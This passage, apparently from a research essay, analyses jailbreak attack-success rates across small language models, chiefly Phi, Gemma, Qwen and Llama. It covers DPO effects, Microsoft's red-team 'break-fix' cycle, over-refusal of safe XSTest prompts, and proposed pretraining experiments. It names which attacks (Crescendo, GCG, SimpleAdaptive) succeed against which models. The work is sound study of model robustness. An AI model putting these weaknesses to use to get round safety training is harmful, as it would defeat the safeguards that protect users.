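| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14% | 24% | 19% | 31% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemma 2B | 14% | 27% | 10% | 45% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 40% | 84% | 24% | 43% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 45% | 49% | 33% | 49% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14% | 46% | 76% | 33% | 47% | 43% |
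| Qwen3 4B | 23% | 44% | 59% | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 16% | 52% | 74% | 12% | 43% | 35% |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 30% | 59% | 76% | 48% | 39% | 53% |
| H2O-Danube3 4B | 49% | 58% | 48% | 56% | 47% | 54% |

The Phi models don't stand out on direct requests. Phi-3-mini, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 3B each gave harmful answers to 10 of the 70 questions. With so few questions, each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

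The Phi models do better on the overall average, but they have serious weaknesses. Against Phi-3-mini, SimpleAdaptive succeeded 87% of the time and PAIR 74%. Phi-4-mini resisted both attacks much better, but Crescendo succeeded against it 54% of the time, which tied for the highest Crescendo success rate of any model in the survey.

A low average can also come from incompetence. Only two of the 59 models, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters and an early version of TinyLlama, had a lower average than Phi-4-mini. This TinyLlama model gave harmful answers to 47% of the direct questions, but its average was only 26% because the more complicated attacks mostly failed on it. Wang and colleagues checked how relevant the answers were and found that weaker models often lost track of the request when it came inside a complicated jailbreak. The average therefore reflects both a model's refusals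 and its ability to understand the attack.

### Which factors go with robustness

Wang and colleagues then looked for properties that go with a low ASR. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures. It runs from −1, where the orders are opposite, to +1, where they are the same. A negative value here means models with more of the property tended to be harder to attack.

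Size had almost no relation to the average ASR, with a correlation of +0.11. Under AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, larger models were actually easier to break, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. The number of pretraining tokens and general ability, measured by the MMLU exam, gave a more complicated pattern:

| Property | Direct requests | PEZ (a suffix attack) | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
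| Pretraining tokens | −0.49 | −0.52 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| MMLU score | −0.71 | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.54 |

Models pretrained on more text tended to resist simple attacks better, but showed no clear advantage against sophisticated ones. More capable models were better at refusing plain harmful requests but worse at resisting attacks that require the model to follow a long, misleading argument.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training details matter more than size. That is plausible, but these correlations can't show which details matter. The 59 models aren't independent, since 12 are Qwen models and seven are versions of TinyLlama. Pretraining on trillions of tokens may also simply be a sign of a well-funded developer, which can afford more safety training.

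They also suggest that careful data curation may help explain Phi-3's safety, noting that Phi-3-mini had a lower average attack success rate than Llama 3.2 3B after training on about a third as many tokens. They call this association preliminary and non-causal. It also depends on which Llama model is used for comparison, since Llama 3.2 1B averaged 29%, lower than Phi-3-mini's 33%.

General capability could account for some of Phi-3-mini's results. The model resisted direct requests well and SimpleAdaptive badly, as the correlations would predict for a capable small model. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B were also far more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive than to direct requests. If Phi's data makes a model more capable, and greater capability changes which attacks work, then the data affects robustness. But any other way of making the model equally capable might have the same effect, which wouldn't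 always make the model more robust.

### How much post-training alone can change

The survey includes three pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained with only SFT and the other with SFT and DPO. The two models in each pair share the same pretraining, so differences between them come from post-training.

| Model | Direct, SFT only | Direct, with DPO | All 12, SFT only | All 12, with DPO |
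|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 19% | 46% | 42% | 61% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61% | 60% | 53% | 63% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41% | 51% | 56% | 63% |

Wang and colleagues report 10% to 40% better robustness without DPO in most cases. For MiniCPM, adding DPO raised the average by 19 points. A single post-training stage can therefore produce a larger difference than the 10-point gap between Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 3B.

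The models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few safety examples. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro saw refusals weaken in the same way when they trained on UltraFeedback. DPO itself probably isn't the cause, since Microsoft also used it on Phi-3, with examples of unwanted behavior as the rejected answers.

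Post-training can also make models much more robust. Wang and colleagues trained three of the more vulnerable models to refuse a changing set of SimpleAdaptive jailbreaks. The models' average ASR fell from 58% to 10%, although Crescendo worked about as well as before. They also tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on examples of safety reasoning. These had average ASRs of 6.7% and 1.6%, far below that of any Phi model. A DeepSeek model of the same size without that training averaged 29%. Some of these gains may have come with more refusals of harmless requests, which the survey didn't measure.

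Microsoft put a lot of effort into this stage for Phi-3. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes what it calls a "break-fix" cycle:

1. The developers assemble safety data from public datasets, in some cases using GPT-4 to write new answers, and from their own examples.
2. They mix it into both SFT and DPO.
3. They test the resulting models on safety and general ability and choose candidates for release.
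4. A separate red team attacks the candidates with direct requests, known jailbreaks, encoded text and multi-turn conversations.
5. The developers use the failures to decide what safety data to add, and repeat the cycle.

After several rounds of safety training, the Phi-3 models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar attacks was probably smaller. Pretraining can't explain the reduction, because Microsoft compared the same models with and without the safety training.

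The same document includes a comparison with Phi-2, a base model that Microsoft released without refusal training. Phi-3's pretraining data is a scaled-up version of Phi-2's. The table shows how often models refused XSTest's unsafe prompts and its safe prompts, which only sound harmful.

| Model | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
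| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused only three of the 200 unsafe prompts, so Phi-style pretraining doesn't teach refusals by itself. It could still make later refusal training more effective, but these figures provide little support for that, because Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and about a fifth as many safe ones.

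Refusal rates on unsafe prompts also vary widely among the three Phi-3 models, from 75% to 96.5%, even though Microsoft pretrained them on similar data. It used the same safety datasets for all three, with slightly more samples for the two larger models. Size alone doesn't explain the range, because the middle-sized model, Phi-3-small, refused most often. Phi-3-small also has a different architecture and an extra 10% of multilingual data, and some of the difference may be noise between pretraining runs. A gap this large between one Phi model and one web-trained model could easily have causes unrelated to synthetic text.

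The choice of test can hide these differences. In Microsoft's own jailbreak test, where GPT-4 plays the attacker in a conversation, 15.0% of Phi-2's responses were harmful, compared with 12.3% of Phi-3-mini's. On XSTest, however, Phi-2 almost never refused, while Phi-3-mini refused three-quarters of the unsafe prompts. Presumably many of Phi-2's responses in Microsoft's test were harmless even though it hadn't refused, so a low harm rate on that test is weak evidence of robust refusals.

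### From Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini

The best evidence in favor of Phi's pretraining comes from comparing Phi-3.5-mini with Phi-4-mini. For the newer model, Microsoft enlarged the pretraining corpus, added Phi-4's synthetic text and improved the filters. It describes its approach to safety training as "almost identical" to Phi-3's, with the main change being safety data translated into more languages. The comparison would be close to an ideal experiment if only the pretraining had changed.

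Phi-4-mini was clearly better against familiar jailbreaks. When Microsoft added known jailbreaks to harmful conversations, the share of harmful responses was 7.5% for Phi-3.5-mini and 1.25% for Phi-4-mini. Llama 3.2 3B had a rate of 8% and Qwen2.5 3B had 14%. Without the jailbreaks, all four models were between 3.75% and 5%. Wang and colleagues found the same improvement with different questions and a different judge, but only for some attacks:

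| Attack | Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 28% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 27% | 4% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 83% | 33% |
| PAIR | 63% | 37% |
| GCG | 46% | 59% |
| Crescendo | 41% | 54% |

Two independent tests found the improvement against jailbreak templates, so it is probably real, but pretraining is less likely to have caused it. If the new corpus had made the model less inclined to continue harmful text in general, GCG and Crescendo should have become less effective too, but both became more effective. It seems more likely that the model learned to recognize jailbreak templates. Microsoft notes that known jailbreaks made Phi-4-mini's responses less harmful than plain requests did, which suggests that the model reacts to the jailbreak's wording. Developers can teach this recognition in post-training, as Wang and colleagues did with SimpleAdaptive.

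Microsoft changed more than the pretraining data. Its red team examined Phi-4-mini separately, and the developers wrote new safety data in response. They added a lot of instruction-following data to post-training, enlarged the vocabulary and altered the architecture. Any of these changes could affect which attacks work.

The larger Phi-4 also had mixed results. On Microsoft's conversation tests, its rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks was 7.3%, compared with 11.1% for Phi-3-medium. But when the simulated user asked it to continue harmful content, its rate was 3.6%, compared with 1.0% for Phi-3-medium and 2.9% for Phi-2. The Phi-3 scores match those Microsoft published earlier, when GPT-4 played the attacker and judged the responses. Abdin and colleagues used GPT-4o for both roles, so the change of judge could explain part of either difference.

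Microsoft's red team also found that GCG suffixes optimized on Phi-3-medium didn't work on Phi-4. This is reassuring about copied attacks, but it doesn't show that Phi-4 resists suffixes optimized against it. When Wang and colleagues ran GCG directly on Phi-4-mini, the attack succeeded more than half the time.

### Gemma and gpt-oss

Google's first Gemma 2B had almost the same average ASR as Phi-3-mini, 32% compared with 33%. Microsoft post-trained Phi-3-mini with SFT and then DPO, while Wang and colleagues list SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback for Gemma. They list Gemma's training datasets as unknown, so it isn't a clean example of a model trained on ordinary web text. But it shows that a small model can match Phi-3-mini's average without Microsoft's recipe.

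The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Gemma 2B resisted optimized templates very well (10% attack success) but optimized suffixes poorly (45%). For its successor, Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 84% and 24%. So neither Gemma nor Phi is robust across every version and every attack. Phi-4-mini's strengths and weaknesses look quite unlike Phi-3.5-mini's, though one would expect them to be similar if synthetic pretraining gave models a characteristic kind of robustness.

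Google trained Gemma 3 using distillation, so some of its refusal behavior could have come from a teacher model.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which makes the model a comparison for filtering rather than for synthetic text. It also had OpenAI's own reasoning and safety training. The model is too large for Wang and colleagues' survey. Even if it resisted every jailbreak in their set, the biology filter probably wouldn't be the reason, since most of their questions are about subjects such as fraud and hate speech.

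A more useful test of gpt-oss would start by removing its refusals, so that differences in safety training mattered less. Researchers could then compare how accurately it answers questions in the filtered part of biology and in neighboring subjects, and do the same for an unfiltered model of similar ability. If gpt-oss did unusually badly only on the filtered subject, the likely reason would be that filtering had left gaps in its knowledge. This result wouldn't be evidence that filtering strengthens refusals.

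### Other differences between released models

Two companies could describe their safety training in the same words and still differ, among other things, in where the answers used in post-training came from. For Phi-4's second round of DPO, Microsoft collected about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair was better. About 5% of the pairs concerned safety or questions the model couldn't answer. Phi-4 was therefore trained partly on refusals from OpenAI's models, and a web-trained model that learned from the same models' answers might refuse in much the same way.

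The model that generates synthetic data can affect the student trained on it, even when the answers look harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that the student's traits depend on both the generating model and the prompts used to generate the data. Its experiments used SFT, so they bear most directly on synthetic answers in post-training. If the same is true of pretraining, textbooks written by two different models could have different effects on refusals, and "synthetic data" is too broad a category.

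The chat-like format of Phi-4's pretraining text could make the model more inclined to answer any request. It could also teach the model to refuse before refusal training begins, if the text included refusals from the teacher model. Researchers would need to search the corpus for refusals before attributing robust refusal to the general quality of the data.

Context length also affects how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions, one with a context limit of about 4,000 tokens and one with a limit of 128,000. The longer-context version was 12 to 16 points more vulnerable to human-written templates, AutoDAN and Crescendo. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with a short context may cut off or lose track of part of a long jailbreak. When a Phi model and a web-trained model have different context lengths, the effect of that difference could therefore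 be mistaken for an effect of the pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues ran each model with its default chat template, as most people would. But the templates differ and can affect whether a model refuses, so a fair comparison would also test every model with a plain-text prompt.

Judge errors are a bigger problem for the lowest scores. The HarmBench classifier agrees with human judges about 93% of the time. Suppose its errors are equally common on harmful and harmless answers. A model that really gives harmful answers to 10% of requests would then have an expected score of

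0.93 × 10% + 0.07 × 90% ≈ 16%.

More than a third of its apparent failures would be mistakes by the judge. The judge's error rate may also differ between models, because some small models repeat the same vague sentence while Phi-4 tends to write long, elaborate explanations.

### A test that would separate pretraining from post-training

Researchers could remove the largest confound by giving Phi-like and web-trained base models the same refusal training, then testing them with the same attacks. Microsoft has already built suitable sets of base models for other purposes. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, which was trained on about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text and 7 billion tokens of earlier data. To measure the value of web data, its developers also trained two variants with the same architecture, one with web text added and one on web text alone. For Phi-4,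 Abdin and colleagues pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text. They found that it scored lower than Phi-3-medium on factual knowledge but higher on most other benchmarks.

A small pilot could give the same SFT and DPO to Phi-2 and an existing web-trained base model with similar size and test scores, repeating the post-training with several random seeds. This wouldn't isolate the effect of the data, because the models would still differ in architecture and amount of training. But if Phi-2 turned out no more robust than the web-trained model, Microsoft's safety training would become an even more likely explanation for Phi-3's results.

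A full experiment would pretrain new models on three versions of the same material:

- filtered web pages
- the same pages rewritten as textbook prose
- the same pages rewritten as questions and answers

Using the same pages would keep the subject matter roughly constant. Comparing the first two corpora would then show the effect of machine-written prose, and comparing the last two would show the effect of a chat-like format. The researchers would have to check that the rewriting model hadn't refused to rewrite harmful pages or added warnings to them, because the experiment would then be testing safety filtering or safety text instead.

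Minder and colleagues needed roughly 790 GPU-hours for each 1.7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, eight runs on each of the three corpora would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, plus the compute needed to rewrite the pages. A well-funded group could afford this.

Every model would get the same refusal training and then be tested with jailbreaks, harmless prompts and benign fine-tuning. The rewritten text may produce more capable models, so the researchers should compare checkpoints with equal test scores as well as equal numbers of training tokens. That would help show whether greater capability explains any difference in robustness.

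Lu, Tang and Cavallaro ran a small version of this comparison, in which 500 million tokens of synthetic textbooks did not visibly weaken refusals. But Phi-4 trained on about 4 trillion tokens of synthetic text, not counting rewritten web pages. An effect too small to detect after 500 million tokens might be obvious at that scale, or Microsoft's repeated rounds of safety training might remove it. To find out, researchers could add safety data in stages and check whether the gap between models trained on the different corpora closes.
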